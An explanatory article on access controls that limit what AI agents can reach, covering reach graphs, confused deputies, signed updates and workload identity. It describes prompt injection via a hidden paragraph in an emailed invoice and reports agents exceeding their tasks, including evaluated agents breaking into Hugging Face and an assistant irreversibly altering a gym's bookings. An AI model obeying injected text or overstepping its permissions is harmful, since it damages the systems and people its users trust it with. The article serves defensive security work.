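# Technical access controls that limit which systems an AI agent can reach

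## What an AI agent can reach and what limits it

Technical access controls limit which computer systems an AI agent can act on. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its outputs become actions on other systems, such as sending a message, changing a record or starting a program. An agent's reach is the set of systems it can act on, directly or through other systems. An agent that misreads an instruction, or follows one from the wrong person, can damage only the systems within its reach.

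Three controls that limit what an AI agent can reach predate the wide use of agents. Signed software updates let a machine refuse a program unless the expected publisher has signed it. Workload identity lets a running piece of software (a workload) prove its identity through evidence of what it is and where it runs, instead of with a stored secret. Safe model file formats hold only numbers and a description of their layout, so loading a file cannot start a program. How well such controls work against agents became a pressing question in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

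*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the usual parts of an agent: the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and a planning workflow. Ordinary software also has tools and data sources, but *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) says agents differ in how the sequence of calls is set. Programmers of a conventional distributed system fix that sequence in code, whereas an agent composes it while running, from text that mixes instructions with whatever the agent has just read. Because the code doesn't show which systems an agent will contact, an administrator can only work out which ones would respond if it tried.

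### Credentials, authentication and authorisation

A system usually responds only to a caller that presents a credential, which is data the system accepts as proof of the caller's identity, such as a key, a token or a certificate. Many credentials are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy.

A system that receives a credential must check who is making the request and whether they are allowed to make it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines authentication as verifying the identity of the person or other outside party making a request. It defines authorising as granting a principal access to certain information, where a principal is the entity that holds the permissions and is accountable for their use. A ledger that authenticates a caller as the invoice agent must still check whether that agent may approve a payment,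 and it can get this second check wrong even when the first is right.

Each boundary also requires fresh authorisation. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it, and that having a tool for an operation shows only that the agent can call the tool.

### Reach as a graph

Draw each system as a point. An arrow runs from system A to system B if a network path connects them and at least one of two further conditions holds: B accepts a credential available at A, or B runs something that A can supply. In symbols, A → B if

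N(A, B) and (C(A) ∩ K(B) ≠ ∅ or S(A) ∩ R(B) ≠ ∅),

where N(A, B) means that a network path exists, C(A) is the set of credentials available at A, K(B) the set that B accepts, S(A) the set of files and programs that A can supply, and R(B) the set that B will run. An agent's reach is every system at the end of some chain of arrows that starts from the agent. Saltzer and Schroeder had a word, "domain", for the objects a principal can currently access directly. That covers the first arrow in each chain and leaves out the rest.

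An arrow exists if B would accept the credential, whether or not anyone intended this or the administrator remembers it.

The two kinds of arrow also give different access. A caller that uses a credential to access B is still subject to B's authorisation rules, and may only be able to read one mailbox. Code that B runs has the authority of the process that runs it, and can use any credentials available to that process for the next step. A graph with only credential arrows can therefore overstate the danger, because a chain continues through B only if the caller can obtain or use what B holds, and an account on a mail server does not expose the server's own keys.

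### An invoice agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to process supplier invoices that arrive by email. The agent sends scanned invoices to a model server, a machine that runs other AI models, and gets text back. It enters the amounts in the ledger and emails the supplier when it finds a discrepancy. If it meets an unfamiliar file type, it installs a reader from the package mirror, the company's internal copy of public software packages. The agent can therefore reach four systems directly: email, the model server, the ledger and the package mirror.

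| System | Credential the agent holds | What the system authorises |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Token for the invoices mailbox | Read messages, send mail |
| Ledger | Finance service key | Create draft entries, but not approve payments |
| Package mirror | Download token | Fetch packages |
| Model server | Upload key | Submit scans, upload model files adjusted to a supplier's layout |

Suppose the finance team created the service key years ago for a reporting job, and the payroll database and the payment system also accept it. The agent can then reach six systems, although nobody has changed the agent, its tools or its instructions. It has no tool labelled "payroll", but it does not need one if it can run commands or send web requests.

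An unsafe file can also extend the agent's reach. If the model server loads files in pickle, Python's built-in storage format, a file the agent uploads can call functions when it is loaded. It then runs as code on the model server, with the server's permissions instead of the agent's. If the server holds a key to the company's document store, the agent can reach that too. If the server also holds a key for publishing to the package mirror, the code can publish a new package there, and every machine that installs updates from the mirror without checking who made them will run it. If one of those machines hosts the ledger, code running with the ledger software's authority could rewrite the accounts, even though the agent's own key only allowed it to create draft entries.

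Workload identity replaces a generic finance key with a credential that identifies only the invoice agent. The payroll database and the payment system can then identify the agent, which has no need to use them, and refuse it access if their authorisation rules exclude it. If an administrator has written a rule that admits any finance workload, the agent can still reach both systems, and the company only gains better records of who used them.

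The other two controls stop supplied content from running with another system's authority, without changing any credentials. A model server that loads only safetensors files, which cannot contain code, still accepts the agent's upload, but the agent can't use that upload to reach the document store and the mirror. The agent can still upload a model that misreads totals. Signed updates cut the link from the mirror to the ledger's machine, because a package published with a borrowed upload key fails the signature check as long as the signing key is stored separately.

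None of the three removes a network path. Egress controls do, by restricting the outside destinations a workload may connect to, and so do sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running code. But the invoice agent needs the paths to its four systems to do its job, so neither control reduces the harm it could do inside those systems.

### Four threat models

A threat model states who might cause harm and what that party starts with. Four threat models matter for agents, and access controls work much better under some than others.

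A thief who steals an agent's credential can use it without the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate attributes such thefts to organisations that keep keys static, share them across several agents or protect them poorly. A thief with a copy of the finance service key and a network path to the ledger can call it from another machine, and the ledger's log records the calls under the key's usual owner. Workload identity is the best defence in this case because it leaves no long-lived secret to copy. It gives less protection against a thief who controls the agent's machine and may be able to request a new credential there.

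Prompt injection is placing text in an agent's input that the agent treats as instructions. It lets an outsider misuse the agent's access without holding a credential or breaking into a system. For example, an outsider could email an invoice with a paragraph, perhaps in white letters on a white page, that tells the agent to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of phishing emails that induce a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. These attacks work because a language model has no internal boundary between data and instructions. There is "only ever 'next token'", in the words of a British official that ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes. Workload identity would not stop the mailbox from being forwarded, because the genuine agent makes the request under its own name, with a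 credential it is entitled to hold.

A compromised supplier already provides a legitimate part of the company's software, such as the package that reads PDF files or a tool that the agent calls. In one hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation connects a third-party scheduling component to its customer-support agent and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, calls account-management functions using authorisation decisions that the agent has cached, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Signatures stop an intruder who has broken into the package mirror, but not one who has broken into the supplier and can sign packages. A safe model format gives stronger protection here because the file cannot carry code, no matter who wrote it, though faults in the program that loads it could undermine this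 protection.

An AI agent can also exceed its task without an attacker. In one form of this, which researchers call specification gaming, the agent achieves its literal goal in a way its designers would have forbidden. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid restarts. Within months, the Directorate (2026) relayed an ABC News report of 10 August about a real case, in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved and which it could not undo. An invoice agent told to clear every overdue bill by Friday might likewise approve the payments itself if the payment system accepts its key.

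That agent has the same position in the graph and the same credentials as the one reading the outsider's email, so both can reach the same systems. A filter on incoming mail could help with the outsider but not with the Friday deadline. Removing the arrow to the payment system helps with both.

### Least privilege

The oldest general advice on how much access to allow is the principle of least privilege, one of eight design principles listed by Saltzer and Schroeder and reproduced in Levchenko's course material *Principles* (2017). It holds that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle applies to an agent that makes a mistake as well as to a thief. They added that it reduces interactions among privileged programs, which makes unintended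 uses of a privilege less likely, and that it leaves an auditor fewer programs to examine when a privilege may have been misused.

Under the principle, the invoice agent would have a ledger key that no other system accepts, and permission to reply to a supplier but not to write to strangers. It might also lose the right to upload model files and leave that job to a person, since suppliers seldom change their layouts.

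The same page gives a related principle, complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object. Under this principle, designers should be wary of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The scheduling component in the Australian scenario caused damage through such remembered results.

Least privilege assumes that someone knows what the job requires, which is often untrue for an agent. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, which actions the agent will need to take.

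Zhou and Zhang address part of this by applying the principle during planning. Among the plans that would do the job well enough, the agent should look for one that requires only permissions it already holds, and ask for more only if it finds none. For example, an agent could prepare a report by processing approved records locally, or by pulling a larger dataset and sending it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, but the task can be done without the extra ones. If the agent is following the second plan, an administrator who grants exactly the permissions it uses will therefore allow more access than the task needs. The proposal is a direction for research, and it relies on software that can compare plans by how much access they expose.

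Limits on individual credentials also do not limit what agents can do in total. Zhou and Zhang observe that if an agent authorized to buy one item passes the job to two helpers, each permitted to buy one, the company can end up with two items even though neither helper exceeded its limit.

### The confused deputy

A program with sensible permissions can still do harm if someone else can direct how it uses them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler and its billing records in a system directory named SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics on the use of language features in a file there, so staff had given it permission to write to any file in the directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user who had learned the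 name of the billing file supplied it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and rejected each. The compiler could not refuse all files outside the user's own directory, because people had good reasons to name them. It could not refuse everything in SYSX, because somebody with legitimate access might want output there. Checking for the billing file by name would have left the other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the extra licence, much as a decision about a finance key made the invoice agent dangerous.

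Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that another party induces to misuse it. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder had defined as unforgeable tickets that prove the holder's right to the object named on them. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and the compiler would hold a separate ticket for the statistics file. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not have directed the compiler to write to it.

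A capability combines a reference to a resource with permission to use it. Agent systems often separate the two. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one recipient, Alice. The system records this permission correctly but then issues a credential that grants only a general right to "send mail". The mail service validates the credential without error and would deliver any message to anyone.

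Prompt injection is a worse form of the same problem. Hardy's compiler received its two file names separately, but a language model receives the company's orders and the supplier's email in a single stream of text. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* argues that defenders should regard prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". Attempts to detect injections, or to train models to rank instructions above data, impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one.

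The capability remedy can still work if software outside the model does the separating. For each incoming invoice, that software could give the agent a capability that permits only one draft entry in that supplier's account and one reply to that supplier's address. If an injected paragraph named another account or address, the agent would be unable to use it. The paragraph could still lead the agent to enter an inflated amount on the draft, so the person who approves the payment has to read the invoice.

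## Signed software updates, 2010 to 2022

Signed updates are the oldest of the three controls. A publisher signs each update with a private key, and customers' machines check the signature with a matching public key. The signing software computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and then combines the hash with the private key. A valid signature therefore shows that someone able to use the private key signed exactly this file.

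A valid signature does not show that a file is the newest version, safe to combine with the other files on the machine, or harmless. If a publisher released a PDF reader in 2019 and attackers later found a security flaw in it, the 2019 file still has a valid signature because neither the file nor the key has changed. A customer also cannot tell the publisher's signature from one made by a thief who has copied the key.

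### One key for everything

*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes two break-ins in August 2008 that showed how heavily publishers relied on single signing keys. At Fedora, which publishes a free version of the Linux operating system, an intruder got into the server that signed official packages. A passphrase protected the key, but staff typed the passphrase on that same server. Fedora then sent its users a replacement key in a package signed with the old key, which the intruder might have had.

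Red Hat, a company that sells Linux, believed that its signing key had stayed safe because custom hardware released it only to someone with physical access. An intruder still got the system to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, and Red Hat had no secure way to make customers' machines stop trusting those versions. Samuel and colleagues therefore treat the ability to have arbitrary files signed as equivalent to holding the key.

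They also compared the update systems of the day, including Firefox, Google's updaters and the main Linux package managers. Every system that signed its files relied on a signature from a single key. None used signed files to show that its information about available updates was recent. Some used SSL, the protocol that encrypts web connections, for this purpose, but SSL requires keeping a key on a publicly accessible server, where it is easier to steal.

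### The four roles of The Update Framework

The Tor Project, which makes anonymity software, had already built an updater called Thandy to deal with these problems. Mathewson (2009) assumed an adversary who runs some of the mirrors and may also have broken into the main repository. He wrote that such an adversary could at worst block updates in a way that users could detect. Samuel and colleagues turned Thandy into The Update Framework (TUF), a design that any update system can adopt.

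TUF divides the power of a single signing key among four roles. Each role has its own keys and signs a small file of metadata, which is data that describes other files.

| Role | What it signs | Where its keys belong | What a thief can do with this role alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that clients trust for every role | Offline | Name new keys for every role, then install malware |
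| Targets | Names, sizes and hashes of the update files | Offline | Nothing immediately |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline, though some projects automate it | Nothing immediately |
| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the current snapshot file | On a connected server that signs automatically | Hide new updates until other metadata expires |

Without the root keys, a thief needs the keys for all three of the targets, snapshot and timestamp roles to install malware. Samuel and colleagues, who called the snapshot role "release", acknowledge that some projects will automate both the snapshot and timestamp roles and protect their keys less carefully. The safety of what customers install then depends almost entirely on the targets keys.

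The targets role can also delegate part of its authority. In a prototype for PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, Samuel and colleagues gave each of more than 8,000 libraries its own role, so a developer's key could sign new versions of only that library. This applies least privilege to signing keys. The snapshot file had to list every role's metadata, so it was about 1.5 megabytes long, or 460 kilobytes compressed. The existing installer, which checked nothing, already downloaded 446 kilobytes on each run.

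### What the client checks, in order

Suppose the invoice agent wants a new PDF reader, and an intruder controls the package mirror. The intruder has kept a copy of every file the publisher ever released but holds none of the signing keys. The client, meaning the update software on the agent's machine, follows an order set by The Update Framework's specification:

1. **Root.** The client starts from a trusted root file that came with the software. If it holds version 5, it asks for version 6, then 7, until it finds no more. It accepts each one only if enough keys from the previous version and enough keys from the new version have signed it. It then checks that the latest root file has not expired.
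2. **Timestamp.** The client checks the signature, compares the version number with the last one it saw, and checks the expiry date.
3. **Snapshot.** The client checks that this file matches the hash and version number in the timestamp file. It then checks the signature, confirms that no targets file has disappeared or gone back to a lower version number, and checks the expiry date.
4. **Targets.** The client checks this file against the snapshot file, then checks its signature and expiry date.
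5. **The update itself.** The client downloads no more bytes than the signed length allows and compares the file's hash with the one in the targets file.

In a rollback attack, the intruder offers last year's version of a program with its genuine metadata. The client rejects it because it has already recorded higher version numbers. A newly installed client has no recorded version numbers to compare, so it relies on the metadata's expiry dates instead.

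In a freeze attack, the intruder keeps serving the files the client last saw, so the client doesn't learn that the publisher has fixed a security flaw. Checking for older version numbers doesn't catch this, but the timestamp file soon expires and the client reports a problem. Samuel and colleagues suggest that where mirrors copy the repository once a day, the timestamp file could expire after one or two days. Root metadata might last several years, since frequent signing would expose the root keys. The intruder can still block the update, because no design can force a hostile mirror to deliver a file. An attacker who can change the client's clock may also be able to hide the expiry.

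In a mix-and-match attack, every file is genuine, but the combination never existed on the repository. The intruder might pair the current version of the reader with an older image library that has a known flaw. The snapshot file prevents this by listing the versions that belong together. The client rejects any targets file that does not match the list, even if its signature is valid.

These protections depend on correct code. X41 D-Sec's *Source Code Audit on The Update Framework* (2022) found "high maturity in terms of security" in the Python version. The Go version, however, had faulty rollback checks, and according to Cybersecurity Help's vulnerability database, an attacker could make clients install older software.

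### Thresholds and shared machines

TUF lets each role require signatures from several keys, so that one stolen key is not enough. Under a two-of-three rule, any two of three keys must sign. Let p be the probability that an attacker obtains a given key during some period, and assume that the three thefts are independent. The rule fails if the attacker gets exactly two keys, which can happen in three ways, or all three:

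P(failure) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

With p = 5%, this comes to 3 × 0.0025 × 0.95 + 0.000125 = 0.00725, or about 0.7%, which is almost seven times lower than the 5% risk with a single key. Requiring all three signatures would cut the risk further, to 0.0125%, but losing one key would then stop the publisher from signing anything. The two-of-three rule lets the publisher keep signing with the remaining two keys.

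The calculation is wrong if one break-in can expose several keys. If the publisher keeps all three on one build machine, an intruder who gets into that machine gets all three. If the chance of such a break-in is 5%, the rule fails 5% of the time, as often as a single key would.

A partial overlap also raises the risk considerably. Suppose the three holders keep their keys on separate machines but manage those machines with the same remote-administration tool. If an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over the tool and getting all three keys, the probability of failure rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725, or about 2.7%, most of it from the shared tool.

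Samuel and colleagues advise publishers to keep keys on separate systems with different passwords. They warn that a small organisation with too many keys to manage will probably store many of them together, which makes the whole set no more secure than a single key. They also recommend generating keys with different software, because a flaw in one generator can expose every key it has made.

### SolarWinds

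TUF's designers assumed that publishers managed their own code securely. That assumption failed at SolarWinds, a US company whose Orion software monitors computer networks, when attackers put a backdoor in Orion updates. The security company FireEye disclosed the backdoor, which it named SUNBURST, on 13 December 2020 in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*. SolarWinds had signed several infected updates between March and May 2020 and posted them on its own website, so administrators downloaded them from the official source with valid signatures.

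The attackers had got into a build server, the machine that turns source code into finished software. CrowdStrike helped SolarWinds investigate, and its report *SUNSPOT* describes a malicious program on the server that waited for an Orion build to begin, replaced one source file, and restored the original afterwards. Channel Futures reported in *SolarWinds CEO Claims Fewer Customers Impacted by Massive Hack* that SolarWinds found the attackers had not modified its source code repository. A programmer who reviewed the stored code would therefore have seen nothing wrong. According to Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate*, the attackers probably inserted the malicious code before the final stages of the build, which included signing.

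The attackers therefore did not need to steal a key. A TUF client would have accepted the infected updates because SolarWinds would have signed metadata that described them correctly. Requiring a threshold of signatures would not have helped either if each key holder had signed whatever the build server produced.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the affected versions, but SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them through SUNBURST. The US government counted roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies, according to SecurityWeek. Some customers never installed the download, and the attackers went on to hack only the targets they chose.

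The backdoor could run programs on the customer's Orion server, and FireEye found that the attackers then used several sets of legitimate credentials to move between systems. In the reach graph, the signed update created the first arrow and the credentials the rest.

### Provenance statements

Orion's customers could check who had signed an update, but not whether it had come from the source code that SolarWinds' programmers had written. A provenance statement, a signed record of a piece of software's source and build process, is meant to let customers check this. A system for producing such records already existed. *In-Toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019), published sixteen months before FireEye's disclosure, described the system and assessed its design against 30 earlier attacks on software suppliers.

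A project that uses in-toto first writes a layout. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *in-toto security self-assessment*, the layout defines the steps from source code to finished product, who may carry out each step, and how files pass from one step to the next. At each step, in-toto's tools produce a signed record of the commands and the hashes of the input and output files. A customer's software then checks that the right party signed each record and that the hashes of the files leaving one step match those of the files entering the next. The hashes won't match if someone swaps a file between the build and the packaging.

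SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades how well a build process resists tampering. Its provenance statement is one of the record types that in-toto supports, according to Wiz's *in-toto Tutorial*.

Provenance might still have missed the SolarWinds attack. The attackers swapped a source file only after the build had started, so a tool that hashed the source files before the build would have recorded the clean version. An intruder in full control of the build server might also have made it sign a false record. According to CNCF, in-toto does not try to dictate how the individual steps are secured.

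If Orion's build gave identical output each time, building the same source on a second, separately run server would have exposed the swap, because the two servers' files would have differed. To avoid detection, the attackers would have had to break into both servers. Like a signing threshold, this protection therefore depends on independence.

### Signing without a stored key

Provenance statements need signatures too, so publishers still have to protect their signing keys. Newman, Meyers and Torres-Arias (2022) proposed a system in *Sigstore* that removes the need to keep keys. They noted that few open-source projects or companies signed their software, and designed the system to make signing easier for developers. Sigstore's public service became generally available on 25 October 2022, according to the Google Open Source Blog.

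When a developer signs a file with Sigstore, the signing software creates a new key pair in memory. The developer logs in through an existing account, such as one at Google or GitHub, and Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that ties the public key to that account. The certificate lasts about ten minutes. The software signs the file, sends the signature and certificate to a public log called Rekor, and discards the private key so that no one can steal it later.

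A customer may check the signature months after the certificate has expired, so they need evidence that the developer signed while the certificate was valid. Rekor is a transparency log, a public append-only record in which others can detect later alteration. It provides this evidence by recording the time of each entry.

Sigstore also depends on TUF, because clients use a TUF root to learn which keys belong to Fulcio and Rekor. Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes five offline root keys, three of which must sign any change to the main keys. If each root key had an independent 5% chance of being stolen, the chance of at least three being stolen would be about 0.12%. An attacker who took over Fulcio could issue certificates in anyone's name, and Sigstore would use the root keys to withdraw trust from Fulcio.

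### How the log proves an entry

Sigstore reported that its log, Rekor, held over seven million entries by December 2022, up from two million ten months earlier. Rekor uses a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two hashes below it, so that a client can check one entry without downloading the rest.

Take a log of four entries, A, B, C and D. Rekor computes a hash for each entry and then combines the hashes in pairs:

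h(AB) = H(h(A), h(B)) and h(CD) = H(h(C), h(D)),

where H is the hash function. It combines these two in turn to get the root hash, H(h(AB), h(CD)), and signs it. To prove that C is in the log, Rekor needs to supply only h(D) and h(AB). The client computes h(C) from its own copy of C, combines it with h(D) to get h(CD), and combines that with h(AB). If the result equals the signed root hash, C is in the log, because nobody can feasibly construct a different entry that leads to the same root.

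The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A tree with 20 levels can hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so proving that one entry is among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A proof for seven million entries takes 23 hashes.

Changing an old entry changes the root hash, so an operator can't do it unnoticed. The operator could still show different versions of the log to different clients. Independent monitors can catch this by comparing the root hashes they have received.

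The log makes misuse visible but does not prevent it. Someone who steals a developer's account can obtain a certificate in the developer's name and sign malware that clients will accept. But clients also require a public log entry, which the developer can find by monitoring the log for their own name. Sigstore's *Security model* warns that misbehaviour by Fulcio or Rekor might go undetected if no outside party monitors the logs. Monitoring would probably not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the company would have seen its own account signing a scheduled release.

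### Signing and an agent's reach

In the reach graph, a signature check shrinks R(B), the set of files and programs that system B will run. This affects an agent in two ways.

The Update Framework (TUF) stops an intruder on the package mirror from substituting another file for the one the agent requested, but it doesn't check whether the agent requested the right one. An attacker might insert a paragraph into an invoice recommending a malicious package that its author has properly signed. If the agent requests that package by name, every check will pass. Sigstore leaves this problem to the customer, who needs a policy stating which identities may sign which software. The same applies to signed model files.

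In the second direction, where the agent passes software on, the ledger's machine will reject an altered package from the mirror only while the agent cannot obtain a valid signature for it.

An agent that writes code for the ledger and can start a build may be able to obtain a valid signature without the key, if the build system signs whatever the agent submits. By Samuel and colleagues' standard, this is equivalent to having the key. An outsider who took control of such an agent could get malware validly signed, as attackers on public packages did in 2025 and 2026. The company can prevent the agent from getting code signed on its own by requiring signatures from two of three people whose keys the agent cannot use, provided that they review the code independently before signing.

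Even without a stored key, an agent that can run commands inside a build job may be able to request a signing certificate in the job's name, because Sigstore lets an automated build system sign under its workload identity.

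## Workload identity in place of stored secrets, 2017 to 2024

Sigstore let developers sign software without storing a private key, and workload identity similarly lets programs call one another without a stored key. Companies often keep such keys in configuration files or environment variables, which are settings that an operating system passes to a program when it starts. Anyone who can read these files or variables can copy the key and use it from another machine.

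*Solving the Bottom Turtle* (Feldman, Fox and colleagues, 2020) suggests searching GitHub, a site where developers share code, for the phrase "client_secret" to see how easily such keys leak. Replacing a leaked key is also risky, because every service that uses it has to switch at about the same time, and a forgotten service may stop working. If the invoice agent's finance key leaked, the company would have to find the old reporting job before it could safely cancel the key.

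Build systems, which compile, test and release software automatically, have the same problem. Avirneni (2025), in *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD*, writes that build jobs reuse credentials across projects and environments, which makes it hard to tell which job did what. The credentials also often remain in logs and command histories.

A company can move its keys into a secrets manager, a central store that releases a key only to an approved program. But the program needs a credential to open the store, and the company has to keep that credential somewhere too. Feldman and colleagues compare this to the story in which the world rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on.

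Workload identity ends the regress of using secrets to protect other secrets by relying on records that other systems already keep. A cloud provider records which machines it started, and an operating system tracks which programs it is running, so neither needs the program to supply a secret.

### How SPIRE issues an identity

In 2016, Joe Beda, a founding engineer of the container-management software Kubernetes, called for a common system of this kind. Google and Netflix had each already built an internal one. The result was SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone), a set of open standards for naming workloads and proving their names. SPIRE is free software that implements the standards.

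A SPIFFE name looks like a web address. The invoice agent's name might be `spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-agent`. Here `example.com` is the trust domain, the set of names for which one authority issues identities. The agent proves its name with a SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document (SVID), which that authority signs.

SPIRE consists of a central server, which holds the signing keys, and a helper program on every machine. SPIRE's documentation calls the helper an "agent", but it is not an AI agent.

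An administrator first registers each workload with the server, stating its name, the machines that may run it and the properties it must have. Vega (2020), in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, gives the example of a payments service that must run on a machine in a particular Amazon security group, in the "payments" area of a Kubernetes cluster, under the account "pay-svc", and from a container image with a particular ID.

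SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* then describes this sequence for a workload on an Amazon machine:

1. The helper starts, obtains a document from Amazon that identifies the machine, and sends it to the server.
2. The server asks Amazon to confirm that the document is valid and looks up further facts about the machine. This check is node attestation. If it succeeds, the server issues the helper an SVID of its own.
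3. The server sends the helper the entries for workloads that may run on that machine. The helper requests an SVID for each one and keeps them ready.
4. The workload asks the helper for its identity, without presenting any credential.
5. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and collects its properties, such as its user account, file path or container image. This check is workload attestation.
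6. If the properties match an entry, the helper hands over the SVID.

Some machines have no cloud provider to confirm their identity. Instead, a security chip in the machine can hold a key that proves it, or an administrator can give the helper a join token. A join token is still a secret, but it expires as soon as the helper uses it, so a copy made after that doesn't work.

How much an identity proves depends on the conditions in the registration entry. If the invoice agent's entry names only a user account, any program the agent starts under that account can obtain the same identity, including a script that arrived in a supplier's email. Adding the file path would not help if the agent and the script are both Python programs, because the operating system would report the Python interpreter's path for both. The company could run such scripts in a separate container with a different image,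 so that the helper can distinguish them from the agent. Feldman and colleagues warn that any property a workload can change for itself is an insecure basis for identity.

### Mutual TLS and rotation

An SVID is usually an X.509 certificate, the format websites use. It contains the workload's name and a public key, and the workload keeps the matching private key. When a browser connects to a bank over the TLS encryption protocol, only the bank presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS both sides do.

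When the invoice agent connects to the ledger, each checks the other's certificate against the trust bundle, a list of the trust domain's public keys. Each also checks the expiry date and has the other use its private key to sign data from the current connection. An eavesdropper who copies a certificate cannot use it in a new connection, because the private key never crosses the network.

SPIRE's certificates last one hour by default. Before they expire, the helper obtains a new key and certificate and passes them to the workload, so nobody has to coordinate a change across services as they would with the finance key. Each new certificate carries the same name, so the ledger continues to accept it.

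Short lifetimes make workloads depend on a working server. The helper's stored SVIDs cover a brief outage, but if the server is down for longer than they last, workloads can no longer prove their identity. Cappos, Gilman and colleagues (2020), in *Scrutinizing SPIRE to Sensibly Strengthen SPIFFE Security (Part One)*, say that a service that cannot verify its callers must refuse them, so an attack on the identity system can also stop the services that rely on it. Shorter lifetimes also make the server sign more often. If 10,000 workloads each renew every 30 minutes, the server signs about six certificates a second, and renewing every three minutes would raise that to about 56.

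### Federation between organisations

Suppose a supplier's billing service also has a SPIFFE identity and needs to send invoices directly to the company's agent. The two companies can federate by exchanging trust bundles. Each publishes its bundle at an address protected by TLS, and the other's SPIRE server downloads it regularly. A bundle holds only public keys, so anyone may read it. Its owner must still protect it from alteration, because an attacker who added a key could issue identities that the other company would accept.

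SPIRE ties each key to the trust domain it came from. An intruder on the supplier's server could therefore impersonate any of the supplier's workloads but not the company's payroll service. Browsers, by contrast, generally accept a certificate for any website from any authority they trust.

### Cloud platforms and build systems

Cloud providers such as Amazon and Google offer something similar on their own machines, a metadata service that a program can call without a stored secret to learn about the machine it is on. According to Vega, SPIFFE differs because it works across platforms and identifies individual processes. A service that identifies only the machine returns the same information to the invoice agent as to any other program running there.

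Build systems have adopted a related method that uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for signed identity tokens. Avirneni describes how a job on GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, gets access to Amazon's cloud. GitHub gives the job a signed token containing its repository, its branch, the file that defines the job and the exact version of the code. The job sends the token to Amazon, which checks the signature and compares the contents with a rule written by the customer. If they match, Amazon returns temporary credentials. Google's and Microsoft's clouds also accept such tokens.

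Avirneni's sample rule admits only jobs from the main branch of one repository. The job no longer needs a stored cloud key, but anyone who can change its definition on that branch can get the credentials. An AI agent with permission to merge code there has the same access, even if it has never held a cloud credential. The customer can also write the rule too broadly. Amazon allows wildcards, so a rule could admit every repository in the organisation and let a job from a forgotten test project deploy to production.

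Avirneni also argues that these rules multiply with every repository and stop working when a team reorganises its build jobs. He proposes that SPIRE identify the jobs instead and issue tokens that the cloud provider accepts. A job would then keep its name when it moved to another build platform, but somebody would still have to write the rule linking that name to a cloud role.

### What an intruder gains from each component

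SPIRE's design treats the network as hostile and assumes that attackers may control any workload. It trusts the hardware, the people who run it, and whichever platform supplies the evidence for attestation. How much an intruder gains depends on the component they take over:

| What the intruder controls | Identities the intruder can obtain |
|---|---|
| One workload | That workload's own |
| The helper on one machine | Those of every workload registered to run on that machine |
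| The server or its database | Any in the trust domain |
| A federated partner's server | Any in the partner's trust domain |

An AI agent that can run commands starts with the access described in the first row. If it exploits a flaw in the operating system, it may gain the access described in the second. The company can limit the damage by giving the agent its own machine, so that the helper there holds no other workload's identity. Feldman and colleagues also advise running the server on separate hardware from the workloads, since an intruder who escaped from a workload on shared hardware might reach the signing keys directly.

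Cappos and colleagues examined an early version of SPIRE, 0.6.1, more systematically. They considered four kinds of attack: tricking the system into issuing a misleading identity, stealing an identity, taking control of a component, and overloading the system. For each, they listed the component an attacker might start from, the component the attacker might target, and the abilities the attacker would need. They then ranked the risks by combining estimates of likelihood and severity. The second part of the analysis (SPIFFE, 2020) concluded that some valid protections, such as splitting SPIRE's programs into parts with fewer privileges, might not yet be worthwhile.

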